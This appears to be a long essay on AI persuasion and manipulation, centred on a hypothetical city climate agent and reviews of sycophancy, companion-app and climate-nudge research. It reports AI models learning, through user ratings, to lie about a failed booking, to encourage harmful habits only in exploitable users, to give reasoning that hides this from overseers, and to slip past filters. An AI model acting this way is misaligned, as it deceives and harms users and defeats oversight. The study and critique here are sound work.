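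An assistant can go wrong by always trusting a person's earlier self or by always trusting their later one. Suppose Alice asks her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food, and later asks for fast food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might soothe her worries about her health until she ate badly and felt content. Her later self would approve, but her earlier self would be horrified. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that held to his original wish would keep him miserable.

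Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives and find a serious flaw in each.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Main flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment | Rewards converting Bob |
| Final reward | The person at the end | Earlier selves have no say, so any change that ends in approval is acceptable |
| Initial reward | The person at the start | Locks in early preferences, and pushes Derek into poetry |
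| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if their preferences change only as they would have anyway | Often permits only doing nothing |
| Myopic reward | The person now, ignoring later effects | Still allows clickbait, and makes the system less capable |
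| Privileged reward | One self, chosen as the correct one | Somebody has to choose it |
| Unanimity ("ParetoUD") | Every self the person could become, each of whom must do at least as well as without the AI | Often permits only doing nothing |

The unanimity rule is too strict to run an agent on, but it works well as a warning. A message about $20 a month wasted on an empty house would probably pass, since it is hard to imagine a version of the resident who would rather not know. The ten-day campaign fails because the resident would not have approved of it at the start. Carroll and colleagues are somewhat reassured that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, in ways most of us find acceptable, without having a theory of how to do it.

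### Models trained on user feedback

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, tested whether a language model would discover manipulative tactics by itself. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users and rated its replies. In each round, the researchers collected new conversations, then trained the model towards the highest-rated ones and away from the lowest-rated.

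In one setting, the user wanted to book a trip, but the booking tool returned an error that the user couldn't see. Users tended to rate the model badly when they heard about the error, so the model learned to say that the booking had gone through, or to ask whether the user really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In another setting, users described a harmful habit and rated the model well for supporting it. Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging drug use, theft and violence.

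Most people in distress would probably not reward that, so the researchers made only some of the users exploitable, with background notes implying that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot. Even when these users made up only 2 per cent of users, the model learned to encourage harmful habits in them while giving everyone else sound advice. It did so even when the notes didn't call them gullible. An agent with a profile of its user would have far more information than a few lines of background.

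When the researchers had a trained model write out its reasoning before replying, it almost always wrote that the harmful advice served the user's well-being. An operator checking this reasoning for bad intent might well be reassured.

These models are small and old by the standards of 2026, and the researchers decided how the simulated users would respond to bad advice. The experiment therefore shows what training does if a few people reward harmful replies, but not how many real people do. Conversations also lasted only one or two exchanges, and extending them to ten made training unstable without adding much harm. The model mostly exploited weaknesses that users already had, which earned reward immediately and so didn't require a long plan like the ten-day campaign.

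A real case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI released and then withdrew an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively supportive. According to OpenAI's *expanding on sycophancy*, the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but together they may have led the model to flatter users. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes a further explanation, that the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had kept flattery in check. Because OpenAI changed several things at once, the episode can't show how much the ratings contributed. The commentary *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem* argues that user ratings and trials on live users will always push a model toward flattery.

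In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) later studied competition rather than conversations. They trained two small open models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Another model simulated an audience of 20 people with different backgrounds, who compared pairs of messages, and training reinforced the one the majority preferred. A second method also trained the models to predict the audience's comments. The table shows how often a checking model found harmful content before and after training with this second method.

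| Model and task | Harmful content | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, social media | Disinformation | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Qwen, elections | Populist rhetoric | 26.7% | 29.9% |
| Llama, elections | Disinformation | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Llama, sales | Misrepresentation | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Llama, social media | Disinformation | 7.8% | 5.5% |

Harmful content increased in nine of the ten combinations of model and behaviour, although the models were instructed to stay truthful. The paper's most striking result, a 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation, is the increase from 1.7 to 4.8 per cent in the first row. It is also unclear whether dishonesty was what won people over. Qwen's misrepresentation of products rose from 0.9 to 1.3 per cent, but its pitches beat the untrained model's in only about 50.5 per cent of comparisons. Real people chose the trained Llama's product descriptions in 56.2 per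 cent of 925 comparisons, so what a model learns from a simulated audience can carry over to a human one. Each message in El and Zou's experiment addressed the whole audience, so the experiment doesn't test the targeting of individuals that Williams and colleagues found.

Rewarding a model for persuasion doesn't always make it more persuasive. In *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, 835 people read texts on ten political questions. The researchers started with an open model and first trained it on conspiracy texts to stop it refusing requests. Training it to imitate persuasive arguments increased the change in readers' attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations. A further stage, which rewarded the more persuasive of two arguments, added only 0.03, which could easily be chance. However, that stage used a fixed collection of old arguments, so the model couldn't try new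 ones on people and learn from the results, as a persuasive agent can.

### Memory and flattery

An agent may flatter a user just because it can see her profile, even if it has learned nothing from her ratings. Researchers call the tendency to agree with users and flatter them sycophancy. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) counts only inappropriate agreement as sycophancy, where a model endorses something it should have corrected, qualified or resisted.

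The researchers prepared 3,298 messages from invented people, each containing a claim whose validity they had labelled. They gave the messages to 14 models, with and without a one-paragraph profile of the sender. Adding the profile raised inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points on average. Across the models, the increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. A long run of unrelated maths, science and coding questions lowered the rate by 1.45 points, so extra text alone doesn't explain the result.

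Even without a profile, the models agreed inappropriately with 34.2 per cent of messages whose senders seemed closed to disagreement, compared with 14.0 per cent of those from open-minded senders. If the household agent recorded that the resident dislikes being contradicted, it might stop telling her when she is wrong about her boiler.

All of this evidence comes from synthetic people and single replies. *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (2025) also linked memory profiles to more agreement, though Llama 4 Scout was an exception, perhaps because it was poor at building profiles. *OP-Bench* (2026) tests for a further problem that only an assistant with memory can have. When a user refers to something she never told the assistant, it says that it remembers.

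Bhattacharjee and colleagues found only weak support, in three collections of human ratings, for the common view that models learn to flatter from the people who rate their replies during training. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 points, often in cases where the user was right. Preferences also depended on who was rating. When users made invalid moral claims, visitors to a public site for comparing chatbots favoured the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while annotators in a project designed to capture diverse values slightly favoured the less agreeable one.

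Automated grading can also introduce flattery. The researchers asked a language model to write marking criteria for values such as supportiveness. Their request didn't mention agreement, but the criteria for supportiveness rewarded replies that "validate their views". After training against criteria for 20 such values, a small model agreed inappropriately 39.9 per cent of the time, compared with 36.9 per cent under criteria that favoured the opposite values. The effect was modest, and the researchers had picked the values most likely to produce it. Still, a city that asked only for a supportive agent could get one that flatters people more.

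### Companion apps and goodbyes

Companion apps offer conversation with an artificial friend or partner, and most earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines how six of these apps respond when a user tries to leave. In 200 conversations on each app, GPT-4o played the user, chatting for four exchanges and then saying goodbye. Two researchers judged whether each reply was emotionally manipulative.

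On five of the six companion apps, 37.4 per cent of the replies to users who said they were leaving were manipulative. The rate was 59 per cent on PolyBuzz, 57 on Talkie, 31 on Replika, 26.5 on Character.ai and 13.5 on Chai. The sixth app, Flourish, which focuses on well-being, produced no manipulative replies. About a third of the manipulative replies suggested that the user was leaving too soon, and a fifth implied that leaving would hurt the companion.

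The researchers then tested five tactics on 1,161 people. Each person talked to a chatbot for 15 minutes, said goodbye and received one of six replies. In a separate study, 1,137 people read a similar exchange and rated how likely they would be to stop using such an app, from 0 to 100.

| Reply to the goodbye | Messages sent afterwards | Seconds stayed | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 0.23 | 16 | 46 |
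| "Before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 3.60 | 98 | 43 |
| Grabs the user's arm | 1.59 | 63 | 74 |
| Demands an answer | 1.46 | 55 | 60 |
| "You're leaving already?" | 0.98 | 43 | 48 |
| "I exist solely for you" | 0.93 | 42 | 70 |

Every tactic kept people talking. People who stayed after the first tactic were curious. Anger helped to explain the extra messages in all five groups, as people wrote back to complain or correct the chatbot. Nobody seemed to stay for enjoyment, and 75 per cent of those who kept writing repeated that they wanted to leave. Guilt didn't explain why people stayed, though it might matter more to someone who had talked to the same companion for months. The participants had also said goodbye because the study told them to, so they may have been easier to keep talking than people with a real reason to leave.

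De Freitas and colleagues don't show that the apps learned these tactics from a reward. The designers may have written them in, or the underlying models may have imitated clingy characters from fiction. But the results indicate what a learning system would find. A system rewarded only for the number of messages would settle on the curiosity hook. If it were also penalised when users quit, it would drop the arm-grabbing and pleading but keep the hook, which made participants no more likely to quit even though they rated it as more manipulative than a neutral reply.

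### Changing what the agent is rewarded for

Shortening the horizon is the simplest remedy. If the household agent's training counted only seven days, shifting the resident would earn a reward of 1.4, compared with 3.5 for serving her. But some influence is rewarded immediately. Clickbait gets a click today and loses trust later, so a recommender with a longer horizon has more reason to avoid it. Carroll and colleagues note that this was one of YouTube's motives for exploring longer horizons. A short horizon would also remove the reward for gradually teaching the resident about her boiler. And comparing versions of the agent over three months could bring the longer horizon back.

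A second approach penalizes the agent for changing people's preferences, but a one-time penalty can fail over a longer period. Suppose the city deducts 6 points once for shifting the resident's preferences. Over 30 days, the agent then earns 14 points by shifting them and 15 by serving her as she is, so it does better to serve her. Over 90 days, it earns 68 points by shifting them and 45 by serving her. A penalty of 0.4 points for every day her preferences remain shifted would work over any period. The agent would then earn 0.5 points a day after the shift instead of 0.9, which is no more than it earns by serving her, so it could never recover the points it lost in the first ten days.

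To apply the penalty, the city would have to know how her preferences would have developed without the agent. She might have become more careful with heating anyway, after a cold winter or a price rise. The city could measure the average change among similar residents without the agent, but that wouldn't show how she would have changed. The penalty would also be as large for teaching her something useful as for pressuring her. Krueger and colleagues think it is often better to remove the reward for changing people than to reward the agent for keeping them the same, since people should be free to change their minds when they hear a good argument.

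Removing the reward means ignoring any gain that comes from changing the user. The city could score every suggestion by how the resident would have responded at the start. If she would have accepted a fifth of the agent's pushy suggestions then, they keep earning 0.2 points a day however compliant she becomes, and shifting her earns 6 points over 30 days instead of 20. The drawback, as the table of objectives shows, is that if she genuinely changes her mind in March, the agent still acts on her January preferences. This method also needs a detailed model of how she responded at the start, which means keeping more of her profile for longer.

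Krueger and colleagues tried a method that needs no such model. They moved each learning program to a different copy of its environment at every step, so that it rarely benefited from changes it had made. This largely removed the problem in their small tests but failed in the simulated news service.

None of these objectives would protect the 2 per cent of users in Williams and colleagues' experiment who were easy to exploit from the first message. Protecting them requires control over what the model learns to say. Williams and colleagues added ordinary safety examples, up to three quarters of the training data, but this did little to reduce the harm. They also had another model discard harmful conversations before training. That often helped, but in the booking task it led the model to a subtler tactic. Instead of lying about the booking, the model talked users out of travelling, and the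 filter didn't catch this.

In the work on memory, Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest a simpler precaution, which is to withhold the user's profile from the agent when a question calls for factual correction. The household agent can tell the resident whether switching off the heating will damage the boiler without knowing about her mother or her dislike of being contradicted.

### Testing for manipulation before release

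Standard tests before release would probably have missed the manipulative models that Williams and colleagues trained. The models often scored no worse for sycophancy and toxicity than they had before training, and when only 2 per cent of users were exploitable, there was no difference in the scores. Adding safety examples improved the scores but left the harmful behaviour largely in place.

Random sampling has the same weakness. If an agent manipulates 2 per cent of its users, an inspector who reads conversations with 100 randomly chosen users has a 13 per cent chance (0.98¹⁰⁰) of missing every manipulated user. If it manipulates one user in 500, the chance is 82 per cent. Simulating the resident, as in the test for late messages, works better because she can be lonely in one run and have friends visiting in the next.

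*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), which extends tests that Google published for Gemini 3 Pro, reports experiments with people in the United States, the United Kingdom and India on public policy, finance and health. It separates efficacy, meaning how much a model changes what people believe and do, from propensity, meaning how often it uses manipulative techniques. An operator needs both figures because a model's propensity may not predict its efficacy.

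A test that finds no manipulation covers only the version tested. An agent that keeps learning from its users can pick up a manipulative tactic a month later, when it will also have a fuller profile of each user, so the operator has to repeat the tests for as long as the agent runs. Someone also has to act on the results. Futurism reports that OpenAI released its flattering update even though expert testers had raised concerns about how the model behaved.

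## Whether a good cause justifies it

A company has little defence for releasing a manipulative chatbot to keep its users coming back. A city that used one to cut emissions would have a stronger defence, because many of its residents share the goal and the damage from one household's heating and flights falls mainly on other people, some of them not yet born. If a good cause can justify using a person's profile to influence her, this should be easiest to show for climate policy.

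### Choice engines

*Brave New World?* (Sunstein, 2024) proposes "choice engines", tools that use some information about a person to recommend what she should choose. Someone buying a laptop might ask for one that costs under $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours on a charge, and the engine would give her a short list. Sunstein imagines laws that authorise or even require such tools.

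He begins his case for them with the failures of policies that treat everyone alike. Home energy reports, which tell people how much energy they use, save money on average, and people would on average pay to get them, but some would pay not to get them. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks can lead people with good self-control to drink less while doing much less for people who lack it, and the average person in one large sample would have paid about $1 to avoid seeing them. So a policy can move average behaviour in the right direction and still leave many people worse off. An engine that knew more about each person could send the energy report only to people who would want it.

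Sunstein thinks choice engines could reduce two kinds of cost. Internalities are costs people impose on their future selves. A buyer may refuse to pay $800 more for a car that would save her $8,000 over ten years, because the savings seem remote. In one study he cites, car buyers weighed a dollar of future fuel costs as only 16 to 39 cents of purchase price. Externalities are costs people impose on others, such as the damage from carbon emissions. An engine could add these costs to the price before ranking the options.

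Suppose one car costs $30,000 to buy and run and emits 40 tons of carbon dioxide over its life, while another costs $32,000 and emits 15 tons. With carbon priced at $100 a ton, the figure Sunstein uses for illustration, the totals become $34,000 and $33,500, so the second car ranks first. The engine could rank cars this way for everyone, or only for buyers who ask. If it showed both rankings, a buyer would see that the second car costs $2,000 more and emits 25 fewer tons, and could decide whether to pay the difference.

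In this example, the buyer asks the question and supplies the facts, whereas the household agent raises subjects the resident hasn't asked about and relies on things she never told it. But Sunstein's argument gives operators a reason to collect more data. He warns that a "coarse" engine, working from a few cues such as age and income, might repeat the faults of mass policies. In *Liberal AI* (2026) he relies on personalisation to explain how an engine can steer people and still respect their freedom. The Regulatory Review's *Harnessing AI to Combat Climate Change* gives his example of a buyer with no interest in electric cars, for whom the engine would recommend an efficient petrol car instead. He concedes that some paternalism remains.

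Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a reply to Sunstein, argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine comes from its working well. Someone who has received good recommendations for years may stop checking them, and her freedom to choose otherwise is then worth little.

### Preventing harm to others

The philosopher Marius Bartmann defends AI-powered climate nudges on different grounds. People usually object to paternalism because a government that steers someone for her own good claims to know her good better than she does. Climate nudges don't depend on that claim, because the city can know from climate science that a flight does harm without knowing what the resident wants from life. John Stuart Mill held that interfering with a person's liberty can be justified to prevent harm to others but not for her own good, and climate nudges seem permissible by that standard.

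Siipi and Koi (2021), in *The Ethics of Climate Nudges*, agree that climate nudges need a justification other than paternalism. They add that the person nudged also benefits, so "all-regarding" may describe these nudges better than "other-regarding".

The two kinds of benefit are hard to separate in practice. Sunstein reports that when the American government estimated the benefits of its fuel-economy standards in 2012, savings on fuel made up 84 per cent of the $633 billion total, and lower carbon emissions made up about 8 per cent, or $49 billion. If the city justifies its agent mainly by the money residents will save, it is again claiming to know what is good for them.

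Preventing harm can also justify open measures, such as taxes and bans, which don't require a profile. If the resident's return flight emits 300 kilograms of carbon dioxide, it does $30 of damage at $100 a ton. A $30 tax on the ticket would make her pay for that damage and let her decide for herself whether the visit was worth it, without anyone needing to find out that she feels guilty about worrying her mother.

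Defenders of nudging reply that taxes are unpopular and that governments can start nudging now. That is a fair reason to give people advice they can see and ignore, but a poor one for hidden influence. A government that turns to hidden influence after voters have rejected a tax is bypassing their decision.

Bartmann accepts that a good end doesn't determine which means are acceptable. He thinks using hidden techniques to exploit people's weaknesses disrespects their autonomy, even when the purpose is to protect others.

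### Nudging and the Green Leviathan

Coeckelbergh (2020), in *AI for climate*, describes two ways of using AI to change how people live, and objects to both. The first is nudging, which leaves people their options but, in his view, fails to respect their autonomy and rationality because it influences them subconsciously instead of appealing to their reason. The nudger claims to know what a person's better self would want and steers her towards it without asking.

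The second is a "Green Leviathan", an authoritarian government that AI assists or even replaces. The name comes from Thomas Hobbes, who argued that people need an all-powerful ruler to escape violent disorder. A Green Leviathan would gather data, set policy and force countries and individuals to comply. Its defenders would call this the only way to save the planet. Coeckelbergh denies that the only alternative to such a ruler is doing nothing. Some European countries already restrict freedom moderately through environmental law, and he expects governments to combine regulation with nudging.

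He leaves open what a democracy should do if argument fails to persuade people. There is less reason to worry about that now than in 2020, because telling models to give facts and evidence made them more persuasive in the large British experiments, though also less accurate.

Siipi and Koi identify further problems with climate nudges, and a profile makes several of them worse.

One problem is that some people reject the goal. Someone who denies that humans are warming the planet may be happy to cycle for his health but object to being steered into it for the climate. An openly labelled nudge lets him refuse, but it may also put him off cycling. An agent that tailors its messages can tell him only about the health benefits, and so recruit him to a cause he opposes. Given how serious climate change is, Siipi and Koi don't think that disclosing the aim is always better. But they note that people's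 beliefs about the climate have little effect on their carbon footprints, which depend more on income and social position. The city would therefore gain little by singling out deniers.

Nudges can also be unfair, because stressed people and those with less education are less likely to notice them and so less able to resist one that makes them lose time or money. Poorer households are also more likely to stay on a green electricity tariff their supplier chose for them, even when it is more expensive.

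A learning agent could add to this unfairness by concentrating on the people most likely to give in. Suppose one resident emits 20 tons a year and accepts 2 per cent of suggestions, while another emits 5 tons and accepts 20 per cent. If each accepted suggestion cuts a person's emissions by 1 per cent, a message to the first saves 4 kilograms on average and a message to the second saves 10. An agent rewarded for emissions saved will send most of its messages to the second, even though the first emits four times as much.

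The city also has to recommend the right things. Scientists agree that flying and eating meat do a lot of damage, but newer products are harder to compare because their manufacture and lifespan also matter. Siipi and Koi think officials may judge this better than most citizens, which counts in favour of specific advice. The agent's advice will still be wrong for some homes, and a resident who has learned to trust it may not notice.

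Finally, Siipi and Koi question how effective nudges are. In the few long studies they found, the effects of nudges faded but didn't disappear, and one was still detectable after two years. Taking small steps may also leave people feeling they have done their share. Nearly two thirds of global carbon emissions trace back to 90 industrial corporations, so they ask whether governments should regulate companies first. They conclude that nudges can supplement stricter policies but shouldn't replace them.

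Coeckelbergh adds that AI itself uses a lot of energy, but this is a weak objection to an agent that works. *Addressing Climate Action Misperceptions with Generative AI* (Remshard, Kyrychenko and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate of 0.42 watt-hours for a short query to GPT-4o. Saving 0.56 kilowatt-hours per room per day, as in the Beijing dormitories, would cover more than 1,300 such queries.

### Three conditions for climate nudges

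Bartmann argues that climate nudges can be acceptable if a society in effect nudges itself. He calls this self-governance and sets three conditions for it:

- Symmetry: the people who start or approve the practice, or their representatives, belong to the same groups that it may affect.
- Democracy: the practice has a mandate from public debate and approval.
- Transparency: anyone can, in principle, recognise the practice and learn how it works.

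His first example is Schönau, a small town in Germany where residents founded an environmental initiative in the late 1980s. The initiative later proposed taking over the local power grid, and the town voted in favour after campaigns and a public debate. The new supplier gave every customer mostly renewable electricity unless they opted out, and by 2006 almost all households were using it. Such a default relies on inertia, since most people never change their tariff. Bartmann doesn't count it as manipulation, because the townspeople discussed the default openly and chose it for themselves.

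His second example is Google Flights, which shows each flight's estimated emissions, puts a green badge on those well below the usual level for the route, and lists a train where one exists. The badge works by catching the eye, so Bartmann applies a test from Noggle, under which drawing attention to a fact isn't manipulative if it helps people give that fact closer to the attention it deserves. The badge passes because emissions are important and invisible. Bartmann thinks the democracy condition hardly applies to a private service, because people can choose not to use it.

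Neither example relies on a private profile. Schönau gave every household the same default, without using AI. The badge depends on the flight, and everyone who looks at that flight sees the same one. The examples show that a public, uniform nudge can meet the conditions, but they don't show whether a tailored one can.

Work on the ethics of nudging rarely discusses privacy. Siipi and Koi analysed 129 papers on the subject and found that 83 discussed freedom or autonomy, while only four mentioned privacy. This may be because some nudges, such as putting fruit at eye level in a cafeteria, don't require information about the people they influence.

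### Whether the household agent could meet them

A tailored agent may not meet the symmetry condition, even if the councillors who approve it live in the city and could use it themselves. In Schönau, a voter knew which default she would get, because everybody would get the same one. A tailored agent treats people differently, so a councillor who never flies can approve a system that will press other people about their flights. The burden may fall mostly on a few people who are easy to persuade.

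Residents voting on the agent would also be voting on messages it hadn't written yet. They could debate its goal, its data sources and a list of permitted tactics, but not the late message about the resident's mother if the agent only discovered that tactic in February, after the vote. To keep its mandate, the city would have to stop the agent from adopting any tactic that residents hadn't approved.

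An agent's mandate can also change while its profiles of people remain. *Of Climate Justice and Magical Realism*, a review of Sunstein's book *Climate Justice*, contrasts his vision of public agencies and choice engines working for the climate with American politics in Donald Trump's second term. A later council could keep the household agent and give it a different goal, whereas Schönau's default could hardly be used for anything except selling electricity.

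Transparency is the hardest condition to meet. A journalist could check Schönau's default by reading a contract, but he would need to see the resident's profile to check why the agent wrote to her at eleven at night. Public scrutiny of tailored messages therefore conflicts with the privacy of the people who receive them. The resident could inspect her own record, but she couldn't see whether the agent treats her neighbours differently.

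The agent also needs to be open about its aim. A message telling a resident that she spends $20 a month heating an empty house is accurate about the money, but the city sent it to cut emissions. She might not mind, but she should be able to find out why the city sent it.

A restricted version of the agent could meet all three conditions. Residents would debate and vote on it, and each would then decide whether to join. The city would publish every message the agent may send and the rule that triggers it, such as "If the heating runs for more than an hour in an empty home, show the monthly cost." Each message would state that the city wants to lower emissions. Residents could see which rule applied to them, and a journalist could read the whole list without seeing anyone's data.

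Publishing the rules would also exclude most of the objectionable tactics. A council would be unlikely to vote for a rule that tells the agent to mention a worried parent to anyone who feels guilty, especially when that person is tired.

The majority can vote for the city to offer the agent, but the agent still needs the resident's own permission to read her calendar. The restricted version also loses most of what makes a persuasive agent distinctive, since it can't invent new appeals or test them on people. Whether that is a serious loss depends on how much personal data adds to persuasion.

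### What the climate trials found

Remshard and colleagues recruited 1,201 American adults whom a standard survey classed as "Alarmed" about climate change. Everyone answered questions about their age, politics, home, car and beliefs about climate action. The researchers then randomly assigned them to four groups. One group talked to a personalised version of GPT-4.1, which received these answers and a list of climate actions with their impacts. It was instructed to recommend only what the person could do, so it wouldn't suggest a heat pump to a tenant. Another group talked to plain GPT-4.1, a third searched the web without AI summaries, and the fourth did nothing.

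Afterwards, everyone ranked 14 actions by how much each cuts emissions and said how likely they were to take each one. The second column shows how many places, on average, people's rankings were off.

| Group | Error in ranking (places) | Intention to take feasible high-impact actions (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised chatbot | 4.01 | 3.56 |
| Plain chatbot | 4.23 | 3.43 |
| Web search | 4.18 | 3.36 |
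| Nothing | 4.26 | 3.40 |

People who used the personalised chatbot ranked the actions more accurately than those who used the plain one, but their lead on intentions could be due to chance. Compared with people who used the web search, they had a clear lead on intentions but an uncertain one on ranking. All the differences are small, and even the best group misplaced each action by about four places. The groups did equally well when they only had to label each action's effect as small, moderate or large.

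Remshard and colleagues acknowledge that the trial can't show what the personal facts contributed, because the personalised chatbot also had the list of impacts. The list probably explains most of the improvement in ranking, since knowing that someone rents her home doesn't help a chatbot teach her whether flying matters more than recycling. The plain chatbot could also adapt to anything people mentioned. And the researchers measured intentions, which often don't lead to action.

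Doudkin, Pataranutaporn and Maes (2025), in *AI persuading AI vs AI persuading Humans*, gave about 1,200 American adults a fixed text, a plain chatbot or a personalised chatbot, each encouraging them to live more sustainably and use less plastic. The personalised chatbot asked about things like age, hobbies and location in its first two turns. The researchers also used language models to run the same experiment on simulated copies of these people and on 1,200 invented people.

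Among the 1,129 real people whose results counted in this trial, neither chatbot changed much. The personalised one slightly raised intentions when it asked people to imagine their future selves, and the plain one slightly raised interest in sustainable products. With so many outcomes and strategies tested, either result could be due to chance. Remshard and colleagues cite the trial as a case of personalised chat backfiring, but intentions fell with the personalised chatbot only in an analysis that pooled the real people with the artificial ones.

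The artificial participants were much easier to persuade than real people. In one comparison, intentions rose by about 1 per cent of the scale among real people, about 11 per cent among their simulated copies and nearly 19 per cent among invented people. A city that tested its agent on simulated residents could therefore predict large savings and use that prediction to justify collecting everyone's data, even though it might save almost nothing.

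In *Nano-targeting or mass appeal, what makes persuasive climate communications?*, Sorace, Robinson and colleagues (2025) tested nano-targeting, a more elaborate form of tailoring that changes each part of a message to suit what a model predicts one individual will like. In March 2025 they showed a representative sample of British adults pairs of climate messages that varied in their opening, the benefit they stressed and their policies in five areas, such as transport and housing. They used people's choices to find which parts were popular overall and to train the model that predicted individual preferences.

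The researchers then tested the messages on a separate sample. One message combined the most popular parts: a positive opening about energy security, tax incentives for green buildings and renewable energy, and investment in new technology. It raised support for net zero policies from 42 to 52 per cent. Nano-targeted messages did better than this one only among people who already favoured climate action.

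Support fell more among people shown messages the model predicted they would dislike than it rose among people shown messages they were predicted to like. Sorace and colleagues conclude that targeting is more useful to campaigns against climate policy than to campaigns for it.

### Whether the personal data was needed

Finding out which message is most popular requires data, but the data can come from a sample. Sorace and colleagues asked some people what they preferred, and a government could show the winning message to millions of others without learning anything about them. Only the volunteers give up any privacy, and they know they are answering a survey.

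Some advice depends on personal facts, since it is pointless to recommend an electric car to someone who doesn't drive. But a person can state such facts in a minute, and the agent can discard them after the conversation. The $20 message needs more information, because the agent has to know that the heating was on while nobody was home. A thermostat with a motion sensor could work this out inside the home and show the cost on its own screen, so the city would never receive this information.

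None of the trials tested the kind of information that makes the household agent intrusive, such as the resident's guilt or the hours when she is tired. Months of such data might cut emissions further. But a city that claims the agent is necessary has to show that something less intrusive wouldn't do, and so far there is better evidence for a well-chosen public message. The seriousness of climate change doesn't alter this, because it gives the city a strong reason to use whatever works but no reason to use data that adds nothing.

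### Health coaches, retailers and political campaigns

Other operators also claim good causes, and Bartmann's conditions, which he wrote for climate nudges, apply to them unevenly.

| Agent | Prevents harm to others | Symmetry | Democracy | Transparency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household agent | Yes | Doubtful if messages differ between people | Possible for a fixed list of tactics | Possible if the city publishes its rules |
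| Health coach | Sometimes | Yes, if the user sets the goal | Needed only if a public body runs it | Possible |
| Retailer | No | No | No mandate, though customers can leave | Possible but costly to sales |
| Political campaign | Voters disagree | No | Not before the vote | Possible if it publishes every message |

A health coach usually can't justify nudging as a way to prevent harm to others, because the person who skips her tablets is the one who suffers. Vaccination and second-hand smoke are exceptions. But the coach often has a better justification than the city, because the user asked for help. When she sets the goal and the limits, as in the smoker's agreement with her agent, she is nudging herself, so the symmetry is complete and no vote is needed. If a health service enrols patients automatically, or an insurer offers a discount for using the coach, somebody else has set the goal,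 and the patients should have a say in it.

The coach also has a stronger claim to personal data, because a reminder is useless unless the software knows which drug the patient takes and when. Short-term success is also worth more in health. Siipi and Koi note that a temporary improvement can count as a success there, whereas climate policy needs lasting change. The coach must still meet the transparency condition as fully as the city does, and access to a patient's prescriptions doesn't entitle it to exploit her fear of dying.

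The retailer fails most of the conditions. A sale prevents no harm to others, and customers don't help approve the tactics. Bartmann excused Google Flights from the democracy condition because people can choose not to use it, and the same reasoning would excuse a shop. This suggests that the freedom to leave is too weak a safeguard by itself. A customer can leave without buying when she sees "Two left", but she can't tell that the shop sent the message at eleven at night because she buys on impulse when tired. The green badge is acceptable because it draws attention to a fact that matters.

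Sunstein shows how easily a seller can use AI to manipulate buyers. In 2024 he asked ChatGPT for a guide to exploiting buyers' biases to sell them an expensive car. It supplied ten tactics, such as showing luxury models first so that the target car looks cheap, and quoting the monthly payment instead of the total price. It also included remarks about ethics, which Sunstein notes a seller could easily ignore. A retailer could run an honest choice engine by ranking products on criteria its customers set, but it would have to accept losing some sales.

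Political campaigners often believe that their cause would prevent serious harm, and some are right. They can't treat that belief as permission to manipulate voters, because elections exist to decide which causes the public supports. A campaign therefore can't meet the democracy condition before the election. It can't meet the symmetry condition either, because its supporters approve the tactics but it uses them on wavering voters.

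The same limit applies to the city if the council moves from influencing residents' heating to using the household agent to win support for its climate plan, which includes the agent itself. Residents' approval would then partly result from the system they were supposed to be judging, so their vote would no longer be an independent check on it.

Transparency applies to campaigns too, but in a stricter form. A voter needs to know both why she received a message about burglaries on her street and what the campaign promised her neighbours, so that she can tell whether the promises are compatible. A campaign would therefore have to publish every version of its messages and say who each was for. The evidence from Sorace and colleagues suggests that a campaign seeking support for climate policy would lose little by sending everyone the same message, while one trying to turn people against the policy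 would be less persuasive if it did so.

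## Who the agent works for

Even if a campaign published every version of its messages so that voters could compare its promises, the company running the assistant would still hold the voters' profiles and decide which campaigns could use them. Benn and Lazar think this power is the deepest problem with Automated Influence. In their view, one encounter with a persuasive system usually does little harm, but millions of encounters give a few companies power over whole populations. The companies can justify that power only by saying that their users agreed to it, and Benn and Lazar think this agreement does little to make it legitimate.

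### What one person's data is worth

A user who trades personal data for a free service may seem to be getting a bad deal. Benn and Lazar say that one party exploits another by deliberately using an advantage in knowledge, power or resources to get the other to accept terms it would never accept if the two were more equal. An art collector does this when he buys a masterpiece for a few dollars from an owner who doesn't know what it is. Similarly, a technology company knows much better than its users how their data can be used.

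Benn and Lazar think this comparison fails for a single user, because one person's data is worth almost nothing. Sampling error shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so losing one person's records out of 10 million would increase it by only about one part in 20 million. They compare the data to a priceless jigsaw puzzle that takes enormous investment to put together. Millions of people each own a piece, and every piece has several duplicates. A free service seems a fair exchange for one piece, and people who couldn't afford to pay can use it too.

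The deal looks worse for users as a group. Together they supply something the companies can't do without, and in return they get access to the services. The companies get most of the money and what Benn and Lazar call the "means of prediction", adapting a phrase from the legal scholar Julie Cohen. For example, during the COVID-19 pandemic, technology companies had data on people's movements and contacts that could have helped health authorities, but governments could use it only on the companies' terms. Executives at Apple and Google therefore decided how to weigh privacy against public health.

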